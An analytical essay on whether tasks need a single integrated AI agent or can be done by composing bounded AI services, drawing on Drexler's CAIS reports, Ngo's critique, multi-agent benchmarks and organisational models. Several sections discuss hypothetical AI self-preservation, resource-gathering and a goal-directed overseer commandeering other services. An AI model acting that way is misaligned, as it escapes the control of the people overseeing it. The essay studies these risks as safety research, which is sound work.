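# Whether some tasks need an integrated agent or can be done by combining narrow AI services

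## What the question asks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed that very capable AI could take the form of comprehensive AI services, a large and growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task for a client. He argued that such a collection could provide everything people want from a single general-purpose agent. Critics replied that some valuable tasks can't be divided into bounded pieces, or can be divided only with worse results. The dispute matters for AI safety because many of the field's worst scenarios begin with one system that pursues an open-ended goal over a long time. If collections of bounded services can do the same work, nobody has to build that system to get the benefits. The question also comes up in everyday engineering, as companies decide whether to give a job to one AI agent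 or split it among several.

### One job, done two ways

Keeping a company's accounts, for example, involves recording transactions, matching the ledger against bank statements (reconciling), entering costs the company owes but has not yet paid (accruing), and producing reports. Most of this comes together at the end of the month, when accountants "close the books". AI systems do parts of this work well but handle the whole job badly. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on such work in July 2026, and the best met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average.

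One way to automate the job is to chain separate services together. Digits (2026), an accounting software company, sells something close to this. Its own model, trained on 180 million transactions, books each item as it arrives. Another step matches the ledger against bank feeds and statements, another drafts the accrual schedules, and fixed checks go over the bookings. An accountant sees the exceptions. Some firms divide the work much more finely. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists 69 finance agents, with separate ones for accruals, for clearing open items and for matching invoices between companies in the same group.

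The other way is to keep one system in charge throughout the task. In practice that system is a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text that continues whatever text it receives. The text it works from at each step is its context, and developers measure the length of a context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By itself, a language model can only produce text. To do anything else, such as look up the current cash balance, it writes a request in a fixed format. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the answer to the context, and the model continues from there. This is called a tool call. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, describes agents as mostly language models making tool calls in a loop.

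Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, made a single agent of this kind the finance chief of a simulated company for 132 months. Each month the agent may make up to 20 tool calls and then takes one action: it closes the books, asks for outside money, or does nothing. Money arrives one to six months after a successful request, and a negative cash balance ends the run, so a decision in March can determine whether the company still exists in August. Only 16% of the runs, across eleven models, lasted the full 132 months. That figure shows how hard the job is, but it is little evidence of whether a chain of services would do better or worse.

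The two designs are more alike than they look. When the simulated finance chief closes the books, the simulator produces the financial statements, so the single agent gets its bookkeeping from something very like a service. The Digits chain ends with a human accountant, who supplies the judgment that the chain lacks.

### The terms

A *task* is any piece of work that somebody sets. A *service* is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This wording is close to Drexler's, who adds that a service is work done for a client, which may be a person or another program. An *integrated agent* is one system that keeps its own memory and aim across a whole task and chooses its own next steps. A *composition* is several services joined to do a larger task. A programmer may fix the connections in advance, which Anthropic calls a workflow,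 or a model may choose them as it goes.

The *interface* is what one part of a composition may pass to another, and how much of it. The arguments depend heavily on it. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) imagine a system that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. The instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400, so by the hundredth transaction a single agent has 41,000 tokens in its context. If a fresh worker instead takes over after every five transactions, with a 300-token summary from the previous worker, no worker has more than 3,300 tokens in its context. The numbers are illustrative, but the tradeoff is real. Each worker has far less to read, but whatever the summary leaves out is lost. The point where one worker stops and the next continues from a summary is a *handoff*.

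The *coordinator* is the part that splits the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. It may be a person, an ordinary program or a model. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Grunt Work Out of Pamarco’s Close*, agents at Pamarco, a maker of components for printing and packaging, check the list of month-end tasks every hour, run those whose prerequisites are complete and email the results. Most of the coordination there comes from the list of prerequisites. Anthropic describes a design in which a central language model determines the subtasks itself, assigns them to worker models and combines their results.

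This last design is hard to classify under these definitions. Drexler counts coordinating other services as a service itself, which is reasonable when the coordinator handles one request and stops. But a coordinator that keeps its own memory and goal throughout a long task, and decides each next step, is an integrated agent by the definition above, and its workers are its tools. The claim that services can do everything is much weaker if one of those services is an integrated agent.

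### Bounded, divided, narrow

Services and agents can differ in aim (whether the work has a defined result and an end), construction (whether the system has one part or many) and competence (whether the system can do one kind of thing or nearly anything). People who argue about them tend to picture a service as bounded, small and specialised, and an agent as open-ended, unitary and general, but these properties can easily occur in other combinations.

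| System | Aim | Parts | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits' booking model, per transaction | bounded | one | narrow |
| Drexler's ideal translator | bounded | one | general knowledge |
| A thermostat | open-ended | one | narrow |
| Several copies of a language model closing one month's books | bounded | many | general |
| One agent told to keep a company solvent and growing | open-ended | one | general |

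Drexler uses translation as an example of a service. A translator takes in text, returns a translation, and is then finished. Knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering would all improve the translation, so a very good translator might know more than any person does and still be a service. LessWrong's short glossary entry *AI Services (CAIS)* similarly describes a service as having bounds on its task, resources and time, and an agent as carrying out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

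Boundedness is a matter of degree, though, which the definition does not fully address. The simulated finance chief's task ends after 132 months, so it is technically bounded, but eleven years is still plenty of time for long-range planning. A bound serves Drexler's purpose only if it is short compared with the plans that would cause concern.

### Where the question comes from

An earlier version of the question drew the line somewhere else. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. Karnofsky complained that the institute took it for granted that a very capable AI would be an agent, and proposed "tool AI" as the alternative. (The idea seems to go back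 to a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, who thinks that systems allowed to act will beat systems that only advise.)

Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores them and displays the best, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short programs that both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data set D. A tool then reports the calculation to the user, including what else A would cause and which other actions score well, while an agent executes A. Programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from what comes after it, so Karnofsky saw no reason why even a very general AI could not run as a tool, and expected it to be far safer that way. If more data would help, the tool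 could report that and leave people to collect it. Commenters on the post soon pointed out that the same separation would let anyone with a tool replace the reporting step with an executing one.

Karnofsky distinguishes advising from acting, which is separate from the three properties in the table. A tool in his sense could be one enormous general system. Drexler's services may act, and his examples include driving. Finance departments face the same distinction in daily practice. Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of the software firm Aptitude, said in CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that analysing data, making a recommendation, preparing an entry for a person to approve and acting autonomously carry different risks and need different controls.

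Drexler adopted a practical hope from the earlier debate, that people could get the benefits of AI without building risky agents. An agent with an open-ended goal has reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal in the long run. Drexler argued that these pursuits waste effort for a service that must deliver a result soon and with few resources. If such services can also do everything valuable, people can decline to build the risky kind of agent without giving up much. Drexler did not think a world with powerful services would be safe in general, since people could still put them to bad uses.

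### Teams of copies

Much of the recent evidence on dividing work comes from teams made up entirely of general language models, often the same one. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) gives the usual definition of a multi-agent system: two or more language models that work on one task, typically with distinct roles, such as generating, refining or validating. Each model's role is set by its instructions. Companies also use one general model for different tasks. Jake Shuster, finance chief of the healthcare company Garner Health, told CFO Upside that bank reconciliations, the monthly close and forecasts are all generated through Claude, Anthropic's general model. Digits, by contrast, uses models it built specifically for bookkeeping.

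A team of copies of one agent is a composition, and each worker with a bounded assignment is a service in Drexler's sense. But the workers are not narrow systems, because any of them could do another's job if given its instructions. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes what amounts to a test of this. The experiment replaced teams of specialised roles with one agent that had a library of skills. On three standard benchmarks (mathematics problems, programming, and questions that draw on several documents), the single agent was about as accurate as the teams, which is roughly what one would expect if the specialisation was in the instructions.

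Evidence from such teams answers only part of the question. If a team succeeds, the work can be divided, and the pieces can pass through the interface that the team used. But this doesn't show that a system with only narrow competence could do each piece, because a general model can use its broad knowledge to interpret a vague instruction or fill a gap in a summary. If the team fails because information was lost between workers, narrow services would probably lose it too, and would be worse at guessing it. Copies can also fail because they make the same mistakes. Anchan and Sen treat the errors of parallel workers as partly shared, since the workers have the same underlying model, so a vote among them corrects fewer errors than a vote among independent systems would. Failures caused by shared errors are not evidence against using a varied set of services.

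### Four senses of "require"

The claim that a task needs an integrated agent can mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The strongest claim is *impossibility*, meaning that no combination of narrow services can do the task, however many resources it uses. For example, if workers in a chain pass on 300-token summaries and cannot reopen the ledger, the last worker cannot reliably give the amount of any one invoice out of ten thousand, because the summary has no room for them all. If the workers can reopen the ledger, the task is no longer impossible. A claim of impossibility therefore means little unless we know what the interface allows. If a valuable task were impossible for narrow services under every reasonable interface, anyone who wanted it done would have to build an integrated agent.

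In the weaker *cost* sense, a composition can do the task, but only at a prohibitive price. In the experiment with skills, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens than the teams and took half the time, so the teams cost a little over twice as much for similar answers. Whether that is prohibitive depends on how much the answer is worth.

In the *quality* sense, a task needs an integrated agent if a combination of narrow services would do it worse with the same resources. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same budget of thinking tokens on questions that require joining several facts. They concluded that unequal computation and context effects explain many of the advantages that others had reported for teams. Cost and quality describe the same tradeoff, since one can compare either the budgets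 needed for a given result or the results from a given budget. A gap in either gives people a reason to build agents, and a larger gap gives them a stronger one.

The last case is *design*, where a good division of the task exists but either nobody can find it or the coordinator cannot. Anchan and Sen cite an example from Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six automated frameworks for building teams failed on a context-heavy task, while an expert's division of the task raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 57.0 to 96.5. Anyone who had tried only the automated frameworks would have wrongly concluded that splitting the task does not help.

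## The argument that bounded services can do everything

The strongest of the four claims is that combining narrow services cannot accomplish some tasks. A short argument defeats this claim unless it comes with added conditions. The argument shows how to turn any integrated agent into a chain of services that behaves in exactly the same way.

### Cutting an agent into steps

An agent works in steps. At step *t* it holds a memory, *m*ₜ, which contains everything it has kept so far, including its instructions. It receives an observation, *o*ₜ, such as the answer to a tool call. From these it computes an action, *a*ₜ, and an updated memory for the next step. If *f* stands for whatever rule the agent follows, then

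(*a*ₜ, *m*ₜ₊₁) = *f*(*m*ₜ, *o*ₜ).

A separate service can perform each of the agent's steps. The first service starts with the agent's initial memory, applies *f* once, carries out the action, passes the new memory to the second service and shuts down. Each service is bounded because it has a definite input, a definite output and an end. If the service at step *t* has the same memory and observation that the agent would have had, it takes the same action and passes on the same memory. The outside world then responds in the same way, so the next service also starts with the memory and observation the agent would have had. The chain therefore matches the agent at every step. If the agent chooses partly at random, *f* gives probabilities instead of a single answer, and the chain produces each possible history with the same probability as the agent.

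Developers already run language models in roughly this way. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next; the surrounding program stores the context and sends it back each time. Han and colleagues' simulated finance chief makes at most 2,772 tool calls and monthly decisions in all, so a chain of that many workers, each making one call or decision and then shutting down, could do the same job and would go bankrupt just as often. The argument still holds for an agent that learns by changing its own internal parameters, but the handoff is clumsier because the agent's memory then includes those parameters, and every worker might have to pass on hundreds of billions of numbers.

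The argument depends on four generous assumptions: the complete memory passes from each part to the next, every part is as capable as the agent, there are as many calls as steps, and somebody already has the rule *f*. Anyone who thinks that services can't do a task that an agent can do has to reject at least one of these.

The complete memory is the obvious one to reject. Passing everything on avoids the losses that come with short summaries, but it requires reading more tokens. In Anchan and Sen's ledger example, a chain with a fresh worker for each of 100 transactions would read 2.12 million tokens, because every worker rereads all the earlier entries. A single run that keeps its intermediate computations reads the 41,000 tokens of instructions and ledger only once.

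Limiting how broad each service may be restricts what the services can do together only if the number of calls is also limited. Someone who wants narrow services could fairly object that each worker in the chain has the agent's full competence. But *f* runs on a computer, which builds it out of tiny logical operations, and a separate, very narrow service could perform each one. This would take far more calls. A large language model performs something like a trillion arithmetic operations for each token it writes, so sending each one to a separate service would be impractical.

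The assumption that somebody already has *f* matters most for Drexler's purposes, because the chain of services is made by cutting up an existing agent. People who have decided not to build the agent don't have *f*, and the argument gives them no other way to get a set of services that does the same work. The argument refutes the claim that bounded services can't do everything the agent does, but it doesn't affect the claims about cost, quality and design.

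The chain also inherits the agent's problems. If the agent had an open-ended goal, the workers pass that goal along in the memory, and the chain as a whole is an integrated agent built out of services. Drexler accepts that stable components can implement "fully general mechanisms", that some configurations could behave in problematic and unexpected ways, and that developers should avoid such designs. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote in *Comments on CAIS*, a critique of Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS), that unless each service has a specific, known task, we could call every lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the standard ways.

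### Drexler's argument from tasks

Drexler wants each part to have a recognisable job, so he argues from the structure of work. His premises are spread over several sections of the 2019 report, but in order they are roughly as follows.

1. People value AI systems for the tasks they perform.
2. No single task calls for every competence.
3. If no service exists for some task, a new one can be developed, and developing it is itself a set of bounded tasks.
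4. Choosing services and joining them for a larger job is also a task, so a service can do it.
5. So a collection that includes services for development and coordination can do whatever a general agent could do.

The conclusion is about capability. Drexler also concluded that general agents offer "no compelling value", a claim about incentives that depends on markets as well as capability.

The first premise is true if "task" covers anything useful, but the argument works only if it is also true when "task" means something that ends fairly soon. Drexler's examples of what people want from AI include driving a car, designing a spacecraft, proving a theorem and caring for a patient. A car journey and a proof both end, but caring for a patient may go on for thirty years. That care can be divided into appointments and prescriptions, but then the records must contain everything needed at the next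 appointment, which again raises the problem of what passes between parts.

Drexler supports the second premise with the division of labour. People learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations separately, which is possible because these fields depend very little on one another. Likewise, managing a chemical plant requires some knowledge of each field, but only a small part of what the specialists know. Drexler adds that a single opaque system doing the whole job would have to reproduce this structure internally, where nobody could see it. It is an empirical question how sparse the links between skills are, and the fields he lists are unusually far apart, much more so than accruing costs and forecasting cash.

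His most interesting evidence comes from a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017. One component sent fragments of sentences to a few "experts", small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The networks all started with the same design and specialised during training, though nobody had assigned them specialisms. So even a task that looks indivisible can be divided. But the specialisms followed peculiar distinctions of syntax and meaning, and they emerged because the developers trained the whole system together. This supports the idea that intelligent systems have parts, but it is much weaker support for the idea that people could have listed the parts in advance and bought them separately.

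The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Drexler divides development into defining a function, designing and implementing it, testing, deploying, gathering feedback from use, and upgrading. He then pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. If a new task falls into a gap between tiles, a second layer of services that learn how to learn new tasks can fill the gap on demand, though more slowly, since the first use requires data and computation for training. A third layer, made up of AI research systems, is broader still but needs more resources. The services can therefore cover tasks nobody foresaw, provided this last layer can develop a service for anything, which is the generality that a general agent was supposed to supply.

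The fourth premise gets the least support. Drexler proposes matching tasks to services by representing both as long lists of numbers, arranged so that a task lies close to the services that suit it. This can work at scale. He cites a 2017 search method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million such lists in milliseconds, and Alibaba's use of it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. But recommending a product only requires finding one suitable item. A search for the nearest service doesn't determine how to divide up a task like closing a company's books, what order to do the pieces in, or what information to pass from each piece to the next. Drexler expects high-level services to delegate and coordinate, as managers do, but he doesn't show that bounded ones can do it well.

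### Whether the claim is true by definition

In one passage, Drexler seems to put the conclusion beyond dispute. He defines the "C" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) as effectively equivalent to the "G" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). To propose that an AGI agent could offer something outside the collection of services is, he writes, "either to misunderstand the CAIS model, or to reject it".

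Taken alone, that definition would make the claim empty. If someone defines a complete toolbox as one with a tool for every job, including the job of making new tools, nobody can object that it lacks a saw. One can still doubt that such a toolbox could exist, or that anyone could carry it. Drexler leaves room for this kind of doubt, since he says a critic may reject the model as infeasible or incoherent. The definition specifies what he claims is possible but is not evidence for that claim.

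The claim can also become empty because Drexler counts useful agents as services, as long as their work is bounded. In a 2018 talk, he said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals, and he included self-driving cars. So if a critic shows that only an agent can close the books, Drexler can reply that this agent is a service. He could say the same of the simulated finance chief and its eleven-year run. The collection of services would then cover every task only because it includes the agents that critics said were necessary.

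The claim is meaningful only once the bounds are specified. It then has three parts: services whose tasks are short compared with the plans that would worry us can together do everything valuable, the coordinator can be bounded in the same way, and new services can be ready before the need for them has passed. The third part could easily be false, because a company facing an unprecedented crisis may have neither the data nor the time to train a service to handle it.

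Drexler also claims that the model works "without sacrificing efficiency or generality", which doesn't follow from definitions alone. His main reason is a parity argument. A general agent would need some way to acquire new abilities and coordinate the ones it has, and Drexler says developers could use whatever breakthrough provides these inside one agent to build services instead. I think that is fair as far as these mechanisms go, if they work equally well when separated. Critics dispute whether they do, so the parity argument can't settle the question.

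### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo had talked with Drexler several times and broadly agreed that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He summed up his objections by saying that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine in a way that can compete with a unified agent.

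For weak services, Ngo's example was his own essay. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, reading and general background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the work of understanding an idea, or how an understanding service would interact with an essay-writing one. He objected to requiring people to specify, or even understand, a system's parts and their connections, because training the system as a whole often finds better ones. He was not claiming that minds have no parts. He also noted that people use mostly the same mental faculties for very different jobs. If many services need the same faculties, he argued, it is probably more efficient to put them in one system, and better still if that system can pick up new tasks quickly without retraining, at which point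 he thought it would be the general agent.

The difficult case for strong services is the overseer, which combines the other services to do arbitrary tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning, and it would probably have to run for very long periods to carry out complicated plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer that the overseer is itself made of bounded services, and that the disagreement would then be about how competitive an overseer divided this way is.

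The guess is close to what Drexler later wrote. His best answer, though, begins by denying that a service's power makes it dangerous. In the 2018 talk he called his ideal translator a mathematical function that takes in one string of characters and returns another. Giving the function more knowledge doesn't give it goals. He also argued that optimising a system harder for a bounded task constrains it more tightly.

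Bounded services work well for translation, which is about the easiest case because the text arrives complete, the output is the whole job, and nothing depends on earlier events. For the work of an overseer, Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the turn of 2026, offers the institution as a model. Several competing AI systems propose plans and criticise one another's. People choose among the plans, with AI advisers pointing out problems and tradeoffs. Specialised systems carry out bounded pieces with fixed budgets, and others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. No part of this has to run for long with a goal of its own. Drexler concludes that the apparent choice between limiting AI's capability and relying on its alignment "dissolves", because the trustworthiness comes from the structure and no single component is critical.

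Drexler points out that human institutions have put spacecraft on the Moon, although nobody involved understood everything. This is evidence that very large jobs can be divided. But the people who divided the work were all general agents, with memories and careers, who noticed when an instruction made no sense and asked about it. The example doesn't show that bounded workers, who forget the project when they finish their piece, could do the same. Having services check one another also requires them to be independent. Drexler repeated an argument that several general agents with the same knowledge and objectives would be effectively equivalent, so having one check another would achieve little. The same worry applies to services if most of them are one language model under different instructions.

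I don't think either side wins outright. Drexler has shown that a service can be both powerful and safe in some cases, so the dilemma doesn't hold in general. The overseer is a harder case, and when Drexler proposed his design for it, nobody had measured how well it performed. Ngo's remaining objection is about quality and cost.

### The argument after language models

The report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. The language models that followed didn't fit the report's picture of the technology. At the 2018 talk, someone asked whether a system that combined general learning with universal competence would be more competitive. Drexler replied that he didn't think it was coherent to train one system on everything, and asked what single reward would teach it organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing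 robots. Learning to predict text has since turned out to teach a great deal of the chemistry and the Greek.

Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and conceded part of this. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but language models turned out to be one general technology that could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He now argued that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt one broad model to many roles through further training or just instructions. This fixes the weakest point in the picture of tiles, the delay before a gap can be filled, because writing instructions takes minutes. But Drexler had argued in 2019 that packing every ability into one agent would add complexity for no benefit, and he now said that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also thought that general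 agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. Because people can prompt a model to act as a dangerous agent, he called the implications for his argument about goals far from reassuring. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025), Drexler argues for specialisation on the grounds that small models take far less computation to train. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the model's size. Drexler calculates that the computation used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with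 5 billion each. The 10,000 small models would have 100 times as many parameters in total as the single large one.

By the same rule, however, each small model trains on a hundredth as much text as the large one, so all 10,000 together use 100 times as much as the large model. Unless the specialists train on largely the same text, developers have to find the additional text. The specialists would also duplicate one another, because each needs the same grounding in language and common sense. If this grounding took 4 billion of each model's 5 billion parameters, the collection would still have about 20 times as many distinct parameters as the large model. If it took more than 5 billion, no specialist would have an adequate grounding, and a larger model would have to interpret every job for them.

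Drexler's essay gives that role to large models. They hold the context, do the high-level reasoning and direct smaller models, so that "generality itself becomes a specialty". He mentions Biomni, a research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni shows how much narrow parts can add, but both sides of the dispute can cite it as support, because a general model directs those parts. Drexler acknowledges one danger of this arrangement, that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous resources while having few abilities itself.

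Drexler's later essays focus mainly on goals. *The Resource Frame* (November 2025) argues that training selects a model for task performance, not for its own survival, so goal-directed behaviour is something the model has learned to produce rather than its organising principle. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as a resource and says that neither large nor small undertakings require "free-running agents pursuing open-ended objectives". Clark (2026), in issue 441 of the AI newsletter *Import AI*, summarised Drexler's view as a turn from singular systems to an ecology.

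Drexler has conceded part of his original position. In 2019 he proposed services that were relatively narrow in competence and bounded in aim. By 2026 he allowed services of any breadth, provided that each had a bounded assignment and people kept the important choices. This version is easier to defend. It is also easier to test, because a team of copies of one general model is now a fair example of what he has in mind. When such a team does worse than a single copy with the same budget, he can no longer reply that the workers were the wrong kind of service.

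## What makes a task hard to divide

Whether a team of copies does worse than a single copy depends largely on the task. Five hundred translators can each take one of 500 instruction manuals and lose almost nothing, but few people would write a novel that way, because the writers would need much more from one another than the translators do. A task is hard to divide if every way of splitting it requires a lot of information to pass between the parts.

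How hard a task is to divide depends on how much information workers must share, whether the dependence between them runs both ways, and whether anyone can tell beforehand what to send. A worker who needs another's finished result can receive it once, but two workers who each need the other's result have to trade drafts until neither draft changes. An invoice number is short enough for any summary, but the summary will probably omit it if nobody knows that it will matter forty steps later.

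### Strong links and weak links

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the basic idea with a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions split each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures even out within each room in a few hours but take days to even out between rooms. So in the short run, each room behaves almost as if the others weren't there. In the long run, the rooms affect one another only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

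Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the links inside each part are strong and the links between parts are weak but not zero. The single thermometer corresponds to a short summary at a handoff. If a task is nearly decomposable, the next worker needs only a few overall results from the previous one.

Simon put the heat flows between cubicles into a table, with cubicles from the same room next to each other. The large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and the numbers outside the blocks are small. The same kind of table can show how the steps of a job depend on each other. The table below covers four steps of a month-end accounting close, with invented numbers from 0 to 10 for how much the step in each row depends on the step in each column.

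| | Match payments | Trace unmatched payments | List uninvoiced costs | Estimate their amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Match payments** | – | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Trace unmatched payments** | 9 | – | 1 | 0 |
| **List uninvoiced costs** | 0 | 1 | – | 8 |
| **Estimate their amounts** | 0 | 0 | 8 | – |

The two 1s are there because a mysterious payment may settle one of the uninvoiced costs, which then comes off the list. If one worker takes the first two steps and another takes the last two, links worth 2 of the 36 points cross between them. If the same job is instead divided so that one worker matches payments and lists costs while the other traces payments and estimates amounts, all 36 points cross.

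### What happens when workers ignore the links

The table doesn't show what it costs to ignore a link. For that, researchers who study organisations use the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) describes it as a standard way to represent choices that depend on one another. A firm makes *N* yes-or-no choices. Each choice *i* contributes an amount *c*ᵢ that depends on its own setting and on the settings of *K* other choices, and the firm's performance is the average:

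*P* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_N) / *N*.

Each choice's contribution is a random number, usually between 0 and 1, drawn separately for every combination of the *K* + 1 settings that affect it. If *K* is 0, the firm can settle each choice separately and will reach the best solution. As *K* rises, there are more local peaks, which are solutions that no single change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere.

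Simon illustrated the two extremes with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar needs about 500 tries. If the dials are silent, the burglar needs about 50 billion billion, because he can't tell whether one dial is right until all ten are.

How hard a task is to divide depends on how the links between choices are arranged, as well as how many there are. *The benefits of coordination in (over)adaptive virtual teams* (2022) compares two arrangements with *K* = 3. In one, the links form separate blocks of four choices, so teams that take one block each don't affect one another. In the other, the same number of links are placed at random, so they also run between the teams' subtasks.

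Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, tested what happens when a firm groups its choices wrongly. Their simulated firm had 30 choices that fell into five true groups, with many links within each group and a few between groups. They split the choices evenly among one to 30 teams. In each period, every team picked one of its choices at random and changed it if the change would raise the team's own score, without checking the effect on other teams.

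A team that chooses settings by their effect on its own contribution can easily make the overall result worse. Suppose one team's choice contributes 0.5 and another's contributes 0.9, for an average of 0.7. If the first team switches to a setting that raises its own contribution to 0.7 but cuts the second team's to 0.2, the average falls to 0.45.

A random starting point scores about 0.5 in this model. After 100 periods, the firm with the correct five teams averaged 0.680 over 100 runs and the firm with a single team averaged 0.663, while the average for the firm with 30 teams was fluctuating between 0.565 and 0.575. Three teams or six did about as well as five, so the division only had to be roughly right. Ethiraj and Levinthal concluded that designers who don't know the true structure should err on the side of integration. The result held when firms could also copy whole modules from one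 another, and reversed only when they had no other way to improve.

However, the comparison favors the five teams, which try five changes per period while the single team tries one. By period 100, they have made 500 attempts and the single team has made 100. By period 1,000, the single team had reached 0.685, slightly above the five teams' score at period 100. The correct division mainly made progress faster by letting teams work in parallel. That helps if time is short, but it would matter little in an equal-compute comparison.

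The teams in the model also never talk to each other, and nobody reviews the whole, so the model poorly represents a team with a competent coordinator. It measures how much quality is lost when links are ignored. Dosi and Marengo (2005) come closer to claiming impossibility in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*. They argue that if a problem has complex interdependencies, a decentralised arrangement is unlikely ever to generate the best solution, so competition cannot select it. But this claim is also about separate searchers, and a wider interface between them could change the result.

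Dividing a task temporarily can help even when its parts interact heavily. *Temporarily Divide to Conquer* compares a simulated firm that decides everything centrally, a firm with two independent divisions, and a firm that starts with two divisions and later reunites them. When interactions are pervasive, the temporary division does best and neither permanent arrangement does well. A possible reason, based on Ethiraj and Levinthal's results, is that some disturbance from other teams can move a firm away from a mediocre solution it would otherwise have settled on.

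### Are real tasks nearly decomposable?

Simon pointed out that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, though they are a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems. His "empty world hypothesis" is that most things are only weakly connected to most other things. To explain this, he described two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts. Whatever they are assembling falls apart if someone interrupts them. One builds each watch in a single run, and the other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex things made of stable parts have time to form, so they are most of the complex things we find.

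Simon's evolutionary explanation for decomposability fits animals and empires better than it fits tasks. He also suggested that the world might look decomposable because people fail to notice or understand the parts that aren't. He thought the evolutionary explanation was at least half the truth and left the rest open.

Drexler and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had much the same disagreement by email in 2019, after Shah published a summary of Drexler's report. Drexler wrote that direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning are probably sparse. He thought this was due to the structure of the tasks, not the limits of human minds. Shah suspected that it was due to those limits, though he admitted he didn't know how to argue the point further. He guessed that people do large jobs in a structured way because they lack the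 brain capacity and data to do them any other way.

A commenter on the summary proposed testing this by training two neural networks on different tasks, connecting their internal layers, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections. If a network that plays Mario helps one that translates Greek, the tasks have links that people have missed. If the connections stay near zero, Drexler's view looks better, at least for networks of that size.

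An example from Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute supports both men to some extent. A driving system that learns only on roads will seldom see a child run after a ball, although this happens constantly on playgrounds. Drexler proposes a separate, broadly trained model of human behaviour that the driving system can consult. This puts the knowledge in its own component, as he says, but driving still depends on what can be learned from playgrounds, and the model would have links to almost every service that deals with people. Simon found something similar in the economy, where most industries deal closely with only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them.

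Even if Drexler is right about skills, he hasn't answered Ngo, whose example was about the steps of one job. A job that needs many skills, such as running a chemical plant, may still divide well, and writing an essay may divide badly even if it takes only one or two skills. A change in Ngo's overall impression of Drexler's ideas could affect any paragraph of *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, so in a table with a row for each paragraph, most of the entries would be large.

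Language models have made it possible to look for such links in actual work. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's finished run as a graph. Each step is a point, and an arrow joins an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action significantly worse. A *bridge* is an arrow whose removal breaks the graph in two. It is a natural place to hand work to another agent, because it is the only link between the two parts.

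Yuan and colleagues found few bridges in coding runs and more in research and everyday office tasks. The scores fit this pattern. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent solved 76.7% of a set of command-line tasks, while three existing methods for running teams solved between 67.5% and 71.5%. On a benchmark of everyday tasks, the single agent scored 53.6, while a team that split the work only at predicted bridges scored 71.8 and read slightly fewer tokens. The researchers examined the runs for bridges after they had the scores, so this is an explanation of the results and not yet a successful prediction.

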